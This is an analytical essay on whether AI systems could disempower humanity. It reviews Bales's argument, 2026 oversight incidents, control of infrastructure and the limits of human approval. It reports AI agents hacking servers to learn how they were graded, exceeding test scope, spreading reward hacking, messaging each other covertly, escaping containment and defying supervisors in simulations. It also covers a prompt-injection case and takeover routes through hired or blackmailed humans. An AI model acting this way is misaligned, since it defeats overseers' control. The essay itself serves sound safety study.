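Gaining resources need not hurt anybody. Someone who invents a better way of mining may leave everyone with more metal. But AI systems might steal what they need if that is easier than producing it, or buy up land and minerals that are in limited supply. They can also use the resources they gain to change the world everyone lives in. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that a person who plants trees or poisons a forest decides what later generations can do and what they will have to bear.

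This leads to domination only if the AI systems go on to use their resources to get power over people. It can lead directly to incapacitation if their goals are wide enough. Systems with modest goals need only modest resources and would leave enough for everybody else, unless there were so many of them that together they used up the world's resources. A system with an insatiable goal might take everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, put this in its most extreme form when he wrote that an AI system need not hate you to have another use for your atoms. Bales finds the thought chilling but points out that nobody has shown that AI systems will have goals that wide.

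This argument would be just as strong if AI systems became so capable that people were neither useful nor dangerous to them, whereas the labour argument would fail. A builder who drains a marsh has no use for the frogs and no reason to fear them, but the frogs still lose their habitat.

AI systems could disenfranchise people by taking so much that people could no longer sustain a civilisation worth having. They could also disenfranchise people who kept enough to live well, as in Bales's example, where humanity keeps the Earth while AI systems shape the rest of the galaxy.

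| Kind of disempowerment | What it takes if AI systems seek power over people | What it takes if AI systems only gain power-to |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Capabilities in the Goldilocks zone; on the looser view of legitimacy, force must also pay better than trade | The systems must go on to use their gains to get power over people |
| Incapacitation | The same, and usually goals of wide scope | Goals of wide scope, and resources that people need and cannot replace |
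| Disenfranchisement | The same, and usually goals of wide scope | Goals of wide scope, and the ability to take most of what shapes civilisation |

More radical outcomes depend on more premises. A mild form of domination requires only that AI systems have some use for people and enough power to direct them. For AI systems to ruin people's daily lives or take over civilisation by force, they must also have broad goals, humans must have failed to control those goals, and force must serve those goals better than trade. In an invented example, if four such premises were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%. This is not an estimate of the risk, because real premises are not independent and the resource argument relies on fewer of them. But it shows why someone can find each premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

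Wide goals are the premise that matters most, because both arguments need them for the worst outcomes. The main exception is the slow handover.

### Ten claims

Bales ends with ten claims on which the case for radical disempowerment depends. Four are about goals:

1. Some AI systems will be goal-driven, meaning that they choose actions because those actions promote some goal.
2. Some of these systems will have goals of wide scope.
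3. Humans will not have enough control over the goals to make them compatible with human flourishing.
4. The goals will give the systems a reason to seek power.

Three are about whether AI systems would succeed:

5. Some goal-driven systems will be much more capable than humans at a range of relevant tasks.
6. Goal-driven systems will outnumber humans.
7. Humans will voluntarily hand these systems substantial power.

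And three are about the circumstances:

8. The Goldilocks zone exists.
9. Force will work better than peaceful cooperation as a way to get human labour and remove human threats.
10. AI systems will seek power-to in settings where their gain disempowers others.

Radical disempowerment could happen even if some of the claims are false, and it would not be certain if all of them were true.

### Goals and power-seeking in late 2026

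The claim that some AI systems will be goal-driven is well supported. A referee of Bales's paper objected that nothing can have goals unless it "gives a damn", which might require a body and a place in a social world. Bales replied that future systems might give a damn, and that a weaker kind of goal-directedness is probably enough to cause trouble. An OpenAI incident in the summer of 2026 supports that reply, because the agents involved acted to improve their grades on an evaluation, whether or not they cared about the grades. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that hundreds of agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them.

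The same incident is some evidence that goals lead AI systems to seek power. Access to another company's servers is a form of power-to, and the agents sought it as a means to a good grade in a test. Because that goal is narrow, the incident shows that narrow goals can lead to more power-seeking than one might expect from Bales's account. It does not support the claim that AI systems will have wide goals.

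Incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models fit the same pattern. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In four other incidents, Claude models got into real systems without permission during security tests. The models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so it is hard to infer their goals from the break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other case as severe. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a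 first scan had flagged, so the search relied partly on one Claude model checking others.

Evidence on whether humans can control AI systems' goals is mixed. Bales lists several reasons for optimism, including that training might instil limits on the means a system will use and that language models might make it easier to give AI systems good goals. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. In later simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found AI agents that secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize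 control. Companies publish the results of alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on the tests.

### METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of the company's models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment as "low". The previous rating was "very low", as a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes.

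METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They called their review "relatively lightweight" because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

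METR's reviewers judged that the models were still too weak. In Bales's terms, this is a reason to doubt the claim about capabilities for now, but it does not support much optimism about the claims on goals. Because the judgement depends on the models being weak, it has to be made again for each stronger model. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

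The models may not stay weak for long. Bales describes two feedback loops that could speed up AI progress. AI tools help to build better AI tools, and profits from AI pay for more research. Diminishing returns might stop either loop. METR, whose evaluators saw extensive non-public data, again judged the catastrophic risk to be low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But it thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz lists among his criticisms of the company that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Although the figure is Anthropic's own estimate and humans supervise the work, this is a clear case of people voluntarily handing responsibility to AI systems.

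The claim that AI systems will outnumber people is hard to state precisely, because one model can run as thousands of separate sessions and it is unclear how many systems that counts as. There is almost no direct evidence about the Goldilocks zone or about whether AI systems would use force or trade, because none has yet been able to choose between coercing a society and trading with it.

### Cheating that spreads

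Bales notes that large numbers would help AI systems seize power only if the systems could coordinate. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied the related question of whether AI agents pick up bad behaviour from each other. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent and counting it again in each new round. The experiments used six commercial models, but about four-fifths of the agents ran on one of them, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

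Each agent had to write a short program and could check it against a set of tests, one of which was wrong. If the right answer to a calculation was 12, for instance, the faulty test might accept only 13. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and required them to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent passed it by writing code that gave the wrong answer.

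When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' submissions, marked "accepted" if the code passed the tests. In the first round the record was empty, but 33% of agents cheated. The cause was a sentence in the instructions saying that code would count as accepted if it passed the tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone and were given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record without the sentence. Many of the agents that cheated in the first round may therefore have taken the sentence as permission.

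Once an accepted cheat was in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid tested whether the record caused this by planting cheats in it. A single accepted cheat raised gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record still cheated. Behaviour varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, though Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

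The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network and left all submissions unlabelled. On one programming problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. On another problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

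These results matter for anyone who tests AI agents one at a time, because a model that behaves well alone may behave badly in a team. But the spread of cheating is not the same as coordinated power-seeking. Vaid's agents each cheated to pass their own test, and did not divide up the work, gather resources or try to get power over anyone. To seize power, agents would also need aims that lasted from one session to the next, and the tendency to cheat carried over only weakly. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, against 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

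Kapoor and Narayanan mention a case closer to coordination, in which OpenAI agents under evaluation used an old wiki website to send each other messages, although they were not supposed to communicate. This shows that agents can find ways to work together against the rules, which they would need to do to seize power jointly, but not that they would try to seize it.

### Bales's doubts and a reply to them

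Bales thinks the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom are right to assume that AI systems will be far more capable than any human and will pursue wide goals without limit. But he finds the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative, and concludes that the matter is unsettled. In a footnote, he says people should be sceptical of extreme views about AI progress and of apocalyptic claims unless the evidence for them is strong, a principle he does not defend in the paper. He therefore counts the speculative evidence against takeover. He also expects people to act to reduce the risks.

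Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky, defend the strong premises in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, and that these are very likely to be the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding. As evidence that progress can be fast, they cite Go, where AI went in about a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

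If AI passed through the human range that quickly in general, the Goldilocks zone would be brief or nonexistent. AI systems would hardly need human labour, and it would not matter much whether they could gain more by force than by trade. The case for expecting disempowerment would then depend on the resource argument, which assumes that AI systems have wide goals that humans have failed to control. Go is weak evidence about the speed of progress elsewhere, because a program can play itself millions of times under fixed rules but cannot practise running a country in the same way. Progress in Go is also no evidence about what goals an AI system will have.

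Bensinger and colleagues have a stronger argument if they object to Bales's rule about extreme claims. The rule works well when a true claim would produce strong evidence in time. But METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and Cotra thinks it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be even a few months ahead. The lack of strong evidence is therefore a poor reason to think the risk is low, though it is not a reason to expect extinction either.

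## Control of machines and infrastructure

Whether AI systems wanted power over people or only resources, they would have to affect the physical world, and would mostly do so through machines that people have built. "Controlling a machine" can mean several things. An AI system has *access* to a machine if it can get the machine to carry out a command, even once. It has *routine operation* if it runs the machine from day to day. It has *exclusion* if it can stop anyone else from running the machine or switching it off. *Dependence* means that people would suffer badly if the machine stopped.

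| | Power grid | Factory | Data centre | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | An agent can open a circuit breaker at one substation | An agent can change the speed of one robot arm | An agent can start a job on the servers | An agent can send a drone a new route |
| Routine operation | It chooses which power stations run, minute by minute | It plans production and runs the line | It assigns jobs, adjusts the cooling and restarts whatever fails | It flies the patrols and picks out possible targets |
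| Exclusion | Engineers can neither overrule it nor disconnect it | Staff can neither log in nor cut the power | Administrators can neither halt a job nor unplug a server | The crew can neither recall the drone nor disarm it |
| Dependence | Hospitals and water pumps need the electricity | No other plant makes a certain medicine | Banks cannot make payments without it | The country has no other air defence |

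An AI system can have access to infrastructure but little other control over it. If an agent gets into a substation's computer and opens a breaker, the engineers can lock it out and close the breaker by hand. An agent that chooses which power stations run has far more influence over the grid, but it hasn't excluded people from control as long as the control room can overrule it. An agent could also exclude people without being able to operate what it has taken over. If it locked every employee out of a factory's computers but didn't know how to make anything there, production would stop.

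People can also depend on a machine without depending on whatever runs it. A hospital needs the grid, but it needs the grid's AI operator only if nobody else can run the grid. The water utility was in that position once it had lost most of its pumping crews. An AI system that people depend on this heavily hardly needs to lock them out of the control room, because they dare not touch the controls.

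If an AI system uses software to lock people out of a machine, they can usually still walk up to it and cut its power. To keep control of the machine against determined people, the system would need guards, robots or a credible threat. Weapons are especially important because whoever controls them can use them to keep control of other machines. Data centres are also especially important because AI systems run in them, and a system that could keep people out of its own data centre would remove their most obvious way of switching it off.

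### Power without a body

An AI system could affect the physical world without a body, though most systems' lack of one is a common reason for not worrying about AI takeover. The usual argument is that many people already change the physical world from a desk by ordering parts, hiring builders, flying drones and telling staff what to do. An AI system that could do any remote worker's job could do the same, with money it earned from trading or research. It could pay, persuade, deceive or blackmail people into renting buildings and servers in their own names, so that the authorities would see only human property. If it already ran robots or military equipment, it would need fewer helpers.

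The best-known version of this argument, from 2022, assumes that AI systems are only about as capable as skilled humans and that, for whatever reason, they work together to overthrow humanity. Whether they could win would then depend largely on how many of them there were.

The estimate of the number of copies relies on training a model taking far more computing power than running it. Suppose that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training would be enough for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or a little over 300 million years. The developer could run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

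Both inputs to this division are rough guesses, and they assume that such a system arrives around 2036. If the ratio between them were a thousand times smaller, there would be 300,000 copies, about as many as the staff of a very large company. A developer that rented its computers might also have spent its whole budget on training, although such a valuable system would presumably attract more money. Developers already run agents in large groups, though with far fewer than 300 million agents. OpenAI used 10,000 together on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematics problem, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

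The assumption that the copies cooperate matters more than their exact number. Many people expect rival companies and states to keep each other's AI systems in check. This might help a great deal if even small differences between the systems' goals set them at odds, but it would not help if they all sided with each other against humans. The 2022 argument assumes cooperation, so it cannot show that a takeover is likely. It does show that AI systems' lack of bodies would do little to protect humans if the systems were numerous, capable and united.

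### Who repairs the machines

Those copies would all run on chips that people make, in buildings that people power, cool and repair. A gas-fired power station stops soon after its pipeline closes, and a coal-fired one burns through its stockpile in weeks or months. Solar panels last for decades, but storms bring down the power lines that carry their electricity. Chip factories need chemicals, spare parts and specialists from many countries. An AI system that killed or drove away the people who do all this work could not replace its machines.

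Automation has reduced the range of tasks that need people. Some factories run whole shifts with nobody on the floor. The chip company NVIDIA sells data-centre software that finds and isolates faults in large training jobs and then resumes the work, in the company's words, "without manual intervention". But if a processor burns out, people still have to make, deliver and install a new one. By late 2026 nobody had automated the whole chain from mines and refineries to chip plants and repair crews, and the chain depends on people as long as any part of it needs them.

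This objection is very strong against a takeover in which AI systems get rid of humans soon and expect to carry on without them, but much weaker against one in which people keep working. Someone who repairs power lines takes instructions from a dispatcher and seldom asks who directs the dispatcher. AI systems could keep paying such people or start threatening them, as in Bales's case of systems that can overpower humans but still need their labour. A strike might defeat the systems, but the strikers would have to know whom they were striking against and live without electricity themselves.

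The objection will also weaken as robots improve. AI systems that could plan years ahead would have a reason to behave well until machines could do the repairs, so good behaviour before then would be weak evidence that they were safe.

### Why an off switch is not yet control

Being able to cut the electricity gives people control of machines only if someone notices that something is wrong, has the authority to shut the machines down, acts in time and can cope with the consequences.

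Suppose the AI system running a national grid starts to overload an ageing line because this saves fuel. The engineer on duty may not notice anything wrong, since her screen shows costs falling. If she does notice, she may need a director's permission to disconnect the system, and at three in the morning the line may fail before he answers the phone. Even if he answers at once, he may refuse, because nobody has balanced the grid by hand for six years and disconnecting the system could black out half the country.

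To notice that a system is failing, people need another source of information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an AI system that monitors hospital reports, wastewater and environmental sensors for signs of an outbreak. The system might become a "single point of dependence", even though dependable monitoring may require a range of experts. If the health ministry let those experts go, an outbreak that the system missed would look the same as no outbreak until hospital wards filled.

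An off switch prevents harm only if the total time needed to notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the machine is less than the time the harm takes, and a faster switch shortens only the last of these steps.

### OpenAI's pause and its halt system

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet, although the company had meant to keep it offline. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it looked for the cause and added further barriers, 日本時事新聞 reports.

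OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert about the problem within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But an automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

Lack of authority does not seem to explain the delay. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had stated that the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes after a highest-priority alert to establish that it is a false alarm, and that the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. If the September alert had the highest priority, the teams missed the deadline by about two hours.

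In November OpenAI described Control Room, a central system for halting jobs on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives 35 seconds as the longest time from a decision to intervene until the model's output stops. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), explains the steps. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is working to remove, arises because that software keeps a temporary record of earlier permissions. Because the system is central, researchers do not have to build a stop function into each of their programs, which some would forget to do.

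However, the 35 seconds are only *S*. In August OpenAI was aiming to issue alerts within 30 minutes, and the teams then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a stop that met both targets could still take an hour. The company has since made the decision in advance for one kind of event. 日本時事新聞 reports that under the safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, a research job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. This should remove most of *D* if the automatic stop works better than it did in September.

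Noticing that an AI system should be stopped may become the hardest part of stopping it. In August OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company also expected models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. People would then rely on some AI systems to detect when others should be stopped.

The pause was a real exercise of control, and it meant abandoning the training run of the model involved. OpenAI planned to start a new one, according to TechSpot. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company promised to resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. No government forced it to stop. That same week President Trump said the United States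 would not be "putting on brakes". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that this was the second pause in less than three months, and takes the new escape as a sign that the security improvements after the first one were insufficient.

It was also a fairly easy case, because the models were in a laboratory, their owner needed nobody's permission to stop them, and no hospital or power station relied on the research. If Control Room itself breaks down, it stops all the model output it governs. This is a safe default in a research laboratory because little else depends on that output, but if a grid operator adopted it, any fault in the halt system could cause a blackout. 凤凰网 reports that Control Room covers OpenAI's research on frontier models, while the company's public services have separate arrangements for emergencies.

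### Weapons and the people who operate them

If weapons had the same default, an enemy could disable them by jamming their radio links. Armed forces therefore have a reason to want weapons that keep working after losing contact with commanders, but such weapons are harder to stop. Armed forces also have reasons to replace human operators. Fujimoto and Benz expect that in an arms race, military leaders will see AI systems as faster, potentially cheaper and free from human limitations, and will eventually think it irresponsible not to adopt them.

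An armed force that automates its weapons gives up an operator who can refuse. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer whose job was to notify the leadership, distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. He was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Fujimoto and Benz regard his decision as an act of disobedience in a system that favoured protocol, and ask whether military AI systems that control dangerous weapons can permit similar disobedience. If such a system is too risky to allow it, they think people should question whether to build the system at all.

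Petrov's job was to pass on warnings, not to fire missiles. A country could therefore keep people in control of every launch and still lose the human judgment he provided, if software alone decided which warnings were real. Targeting systems such as the American military's Maven, which help people choose what to attack, raise a related concern that software could influence what information the people in charge see.

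One lucky escape doesn't prove that human operators make weapons safer overall. A person can also ignore a real warning, panic or fire without orders, and better software might have recognised the clouds. But once AI replaces the operators, an order from a human or another AI no longer depends on many people deciding separately whether to obey. If an order needs a hundred human crews to carry it out, any of them may refuse, and for different reasons. A hundred copies of the same model, given the same information, would probably all obey or all refuse.

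Training AI systems to disobey more often would not restore this protection. Petrov's disobedience was valuable because he correctly doubted a warning of attack, but a machine can also disobey by attacking. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which language models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, deployed nuclear weapons against a supervisor's commands. Those models are old by the standards of late 2026 and the situations were simulated, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would behave in a real command post.

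Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might sensibly insist that its *adversaries* keep humans in control of their weapons, even if it doesn't trust those humans, as long as it fears them less than a fully autonomous system that pursues military objectives without compassion. Compliance would be hard to check. A Cold War treaty banned one type of Soviet missile but allowed another that looked identical, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument can show whether a person or a program decides when to launch a missile, and an army could change the software the day after the inspectors left.

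### What control of machines can bring about

An AI system that ran a country's power grid and could keep everyone else out would dominate the population in Pettit's sense, even if it never cut the power. A long power cut could incapacitate people on a large scale, as pumps, hospitals and cold stores failed. With enough weapons, the system could kill them, even if its machines broke down soon afterwards. It could do all of this without legal authority, an official position or anyone's consent.

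Ruling a society through machines alone would be much harder. An AI system would have to keep repair crews working, or have robots to replace them, and keep away anyone who could cut a cable. Threats might make a government surrender, but somebody would still have to collect taxes, staff schools and run chip plants. By controlling machines, the system could stop a society from doing things, but to make it do something new, it would also need people to carry out its instructions or machines that could do all of their work.

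Software that operates a machine often does not make the important choices about its use. During a winter power shortage, the software that runs a grid may cut off one district after another to keep the rest supplied, faster than any engineer could. But it follows a list of priorities, and whoever wrote that list decided in advance that the steelworks would lose power before the hospital.

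## Control of decisions that a human approves

Suppose an AI system drafted that list of priorities and the energy minister signed it. Legally, the minister decided that the steelworks would lose power before the hospital. Whether she decided it in practice depends on what happened before she received the list.

A decision that a human approves has four stages: someone chooses the question, selects the evidence, drafts the options and approves one of them. The choice of question affects which options are considered. For example, if the question is which districts should lose electricity first, the answer will be a list of districts. Asking how the country can get through a cold week might instead lead to paying the steelworks to close for five days, and perhaps no district would need to lose electricity.

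The minister's department then receives 900 submissions, and the AI system picks twelve for her to read. A letter about patients who run dialysis machines at home isn't among them. The system drafts three lists that differ in how they treat shops and offices, but all three cut off the same eastern suburbs first. The minister approves the second list.

She still has all her formal rights. She could refuse to sign, ask for a fourth list or demand all 900 submissions. But nothing she has been shown gives her a reason to, and the grid operator needs a list by Friday. The eastern suburbs come first on all three lists, so her approval makes no difference to the people who live there.

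A minister can let AI prepare her decisions without losing control of them, but she loses control if she can no longer tell when she should refuse. Ministers have always relied on officials to prepare their decisions, and few people would say that the officials had taken over. However, a minister can question her officials, who disagree with each other, and she can ask another department for a second opinion. That opinion would be worth much less if the same AI model had prepared both departments' papers.

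The same thing can happen with much smaller decisions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an AI agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request seems harmless because the user has allowed the agent to write to the auditor and the file name looks ordinary. An ordinary approval prompt shows only this last step, so the user doesn't see that the agent copied the raw invoices into the file several steps earlier.

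### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats worried about autonomous weapons began to demand "meaningful human control" over them without defining it exactly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions for it. They first point out that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. Someone whose whole job is to push a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but has too little information and too few options to influence what happens.

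Their *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The system includes the people who operate it as well as the software. It must be one that would have behaved differently if the relevant facts or reasons had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this test from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and illustrate it with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. The program gave good results, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

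Their *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The responsibility can come from an earlier choice. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of an accident, but is still responsible for having chosen to drink.

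Both conditions can fail when an official approves what an AI system has drafted. In an invented example, the official signs refusals of housing benefit. One applicant lost most of her income last month because she stopped work to look after her father. The law counts this as a reason to pay her, but the software takes incomes from last year's tax records. It would have drafted the same refusal if she had kept working, so the decision does not track the reason that matters. Even a conscientious official will not notice this if she sees only the software's summary.

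Suppose also that the software often misreads handwritten letters. Its engineers know this but assume that the official reads the letters herself. The official knows that she must answer for the refusals, but she believes that the software reads handwriting perfectly. So no one both understands the system and feels responsible for its decisions, even though the official's signature is required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same "responsibility gap" between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it.

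They suggest that people who use such a system have a duty to check beforehand whether it will let them do what they ought to do, and that its designers have a duty not to make this check unreasonably hard. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, reach a similar conclusion about government offices. They argue that AI does not inevitably make responsibility disappear, and that when responsibility does disappear, the cause is how people designed the technology and the institution around it. One of their rules is that officials whose work AI supports must be able to check that it is working correctly.

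The two conditions are less demanding than the phrase "meaningful human control" suggests. The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it. The tracing condition requires only one suitable person, who might be an engineer at a foreign supplier. A benefits system could therefore meet both conditions even if the official who signs the letters contributes nothing. In that case, people other than the official would control its decisions. If a system fails the conditions, it is doubtful that any human controls its decisions in the sense that matters for responsibility.

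### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Hossain and colleagues tested how well people judge requests from AI agents. They asked each of 80 volunteers to approve or deny twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays, with 20 people assigned to each display.

| What the reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
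|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of what the action would amount to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers who saw an ordinary prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Giving them more information reduced unsafe approvals but took more time. The benefit of organising that information better is uncertain, because the 95% interval for its effect runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, reviewers with the additional information approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests, whether or not it was better organised.

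These volunteers had some advantages over a real reviewer. Half of their requests were unsafe, so they had plenty of practice at refusing, and they made only twelve decisions. A reviewer who sees one bad request in a hundred may well become less careful. But the volunteers had no stake in the data, and a person protecting their own bank records might check more carefully.

A better display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual log of steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had a large effect. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

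Wrong suggestions from an AI can mislead experts too, though less often than beginners. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

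People who benefit most from AI advice may also be least able to catch its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Human approval is therefore likely to be least reliable when the reviewer is inexperienced or the output is hard to check, which is also when it is most needed.

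#### A court that checks its files

The most encouraging experiment concerns default judgments, which let a creditor win a lawsuit over a debt when the person sued does not respond. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in about four minutes per case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 92 such requests. Six had defects that should have prevented a default judgment, but the court had rejected none of them on these grounds.

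Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that recommends whether each requirement is met and links its recommendation to passages in the court file. They trained 66 law students and gave each twelve cases, with at most ten minutes per case. The students who had the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, averaged across requirements, and took about 26% less time. They relied on some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them.

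The students who worked without AI also did much better than the court. They rejected 8 of the 11 cases with a defect serious enough to prevent judgment, and the students with the assistant rejected 9. The numbers are small and the cases were not the same, but the students had a checklist and more than twice as much time as court staff, which may have mattered more for catching serious defects than the AI did.

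### Four hundred files a day

Limited time can lead a human to approve an AI system's errors. In an invented example, an official has an eight-hour day to approve 400 files, each with a decision drafted by an AI system. That gives her 72 seconds per file if she takes no breaks. The AI system is wrong in 2% of the files, which is 8 errors a day, and she catches 2 of them and approves the other 6.

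A quarter is a pessimistic but not absurd guess. It lies between the results for the inexperienced and the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, and Hossain's volunteers did better with fewer cases. If the official never rejects a good decision, she changes the outcome of 2 files in 400, and the AI system determines the other 398. Those 2 matter to the people concerned, but her signatures on the rest make her seem to decide more than she does.

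She could check fewer files more carefully. The research assistants who checked cases for Worledge and colleagues took about 14 minutes each, and at that speed she could check 34 files a day. If she picked them at random, they would contain fewer than one error a day on average, so she would stop fewer errors than before. But over a few months, her checks would give her employer a good estimate of how often the AI system is wrong. To check every file that carefully, the office would need almost twelve officials instead of one.

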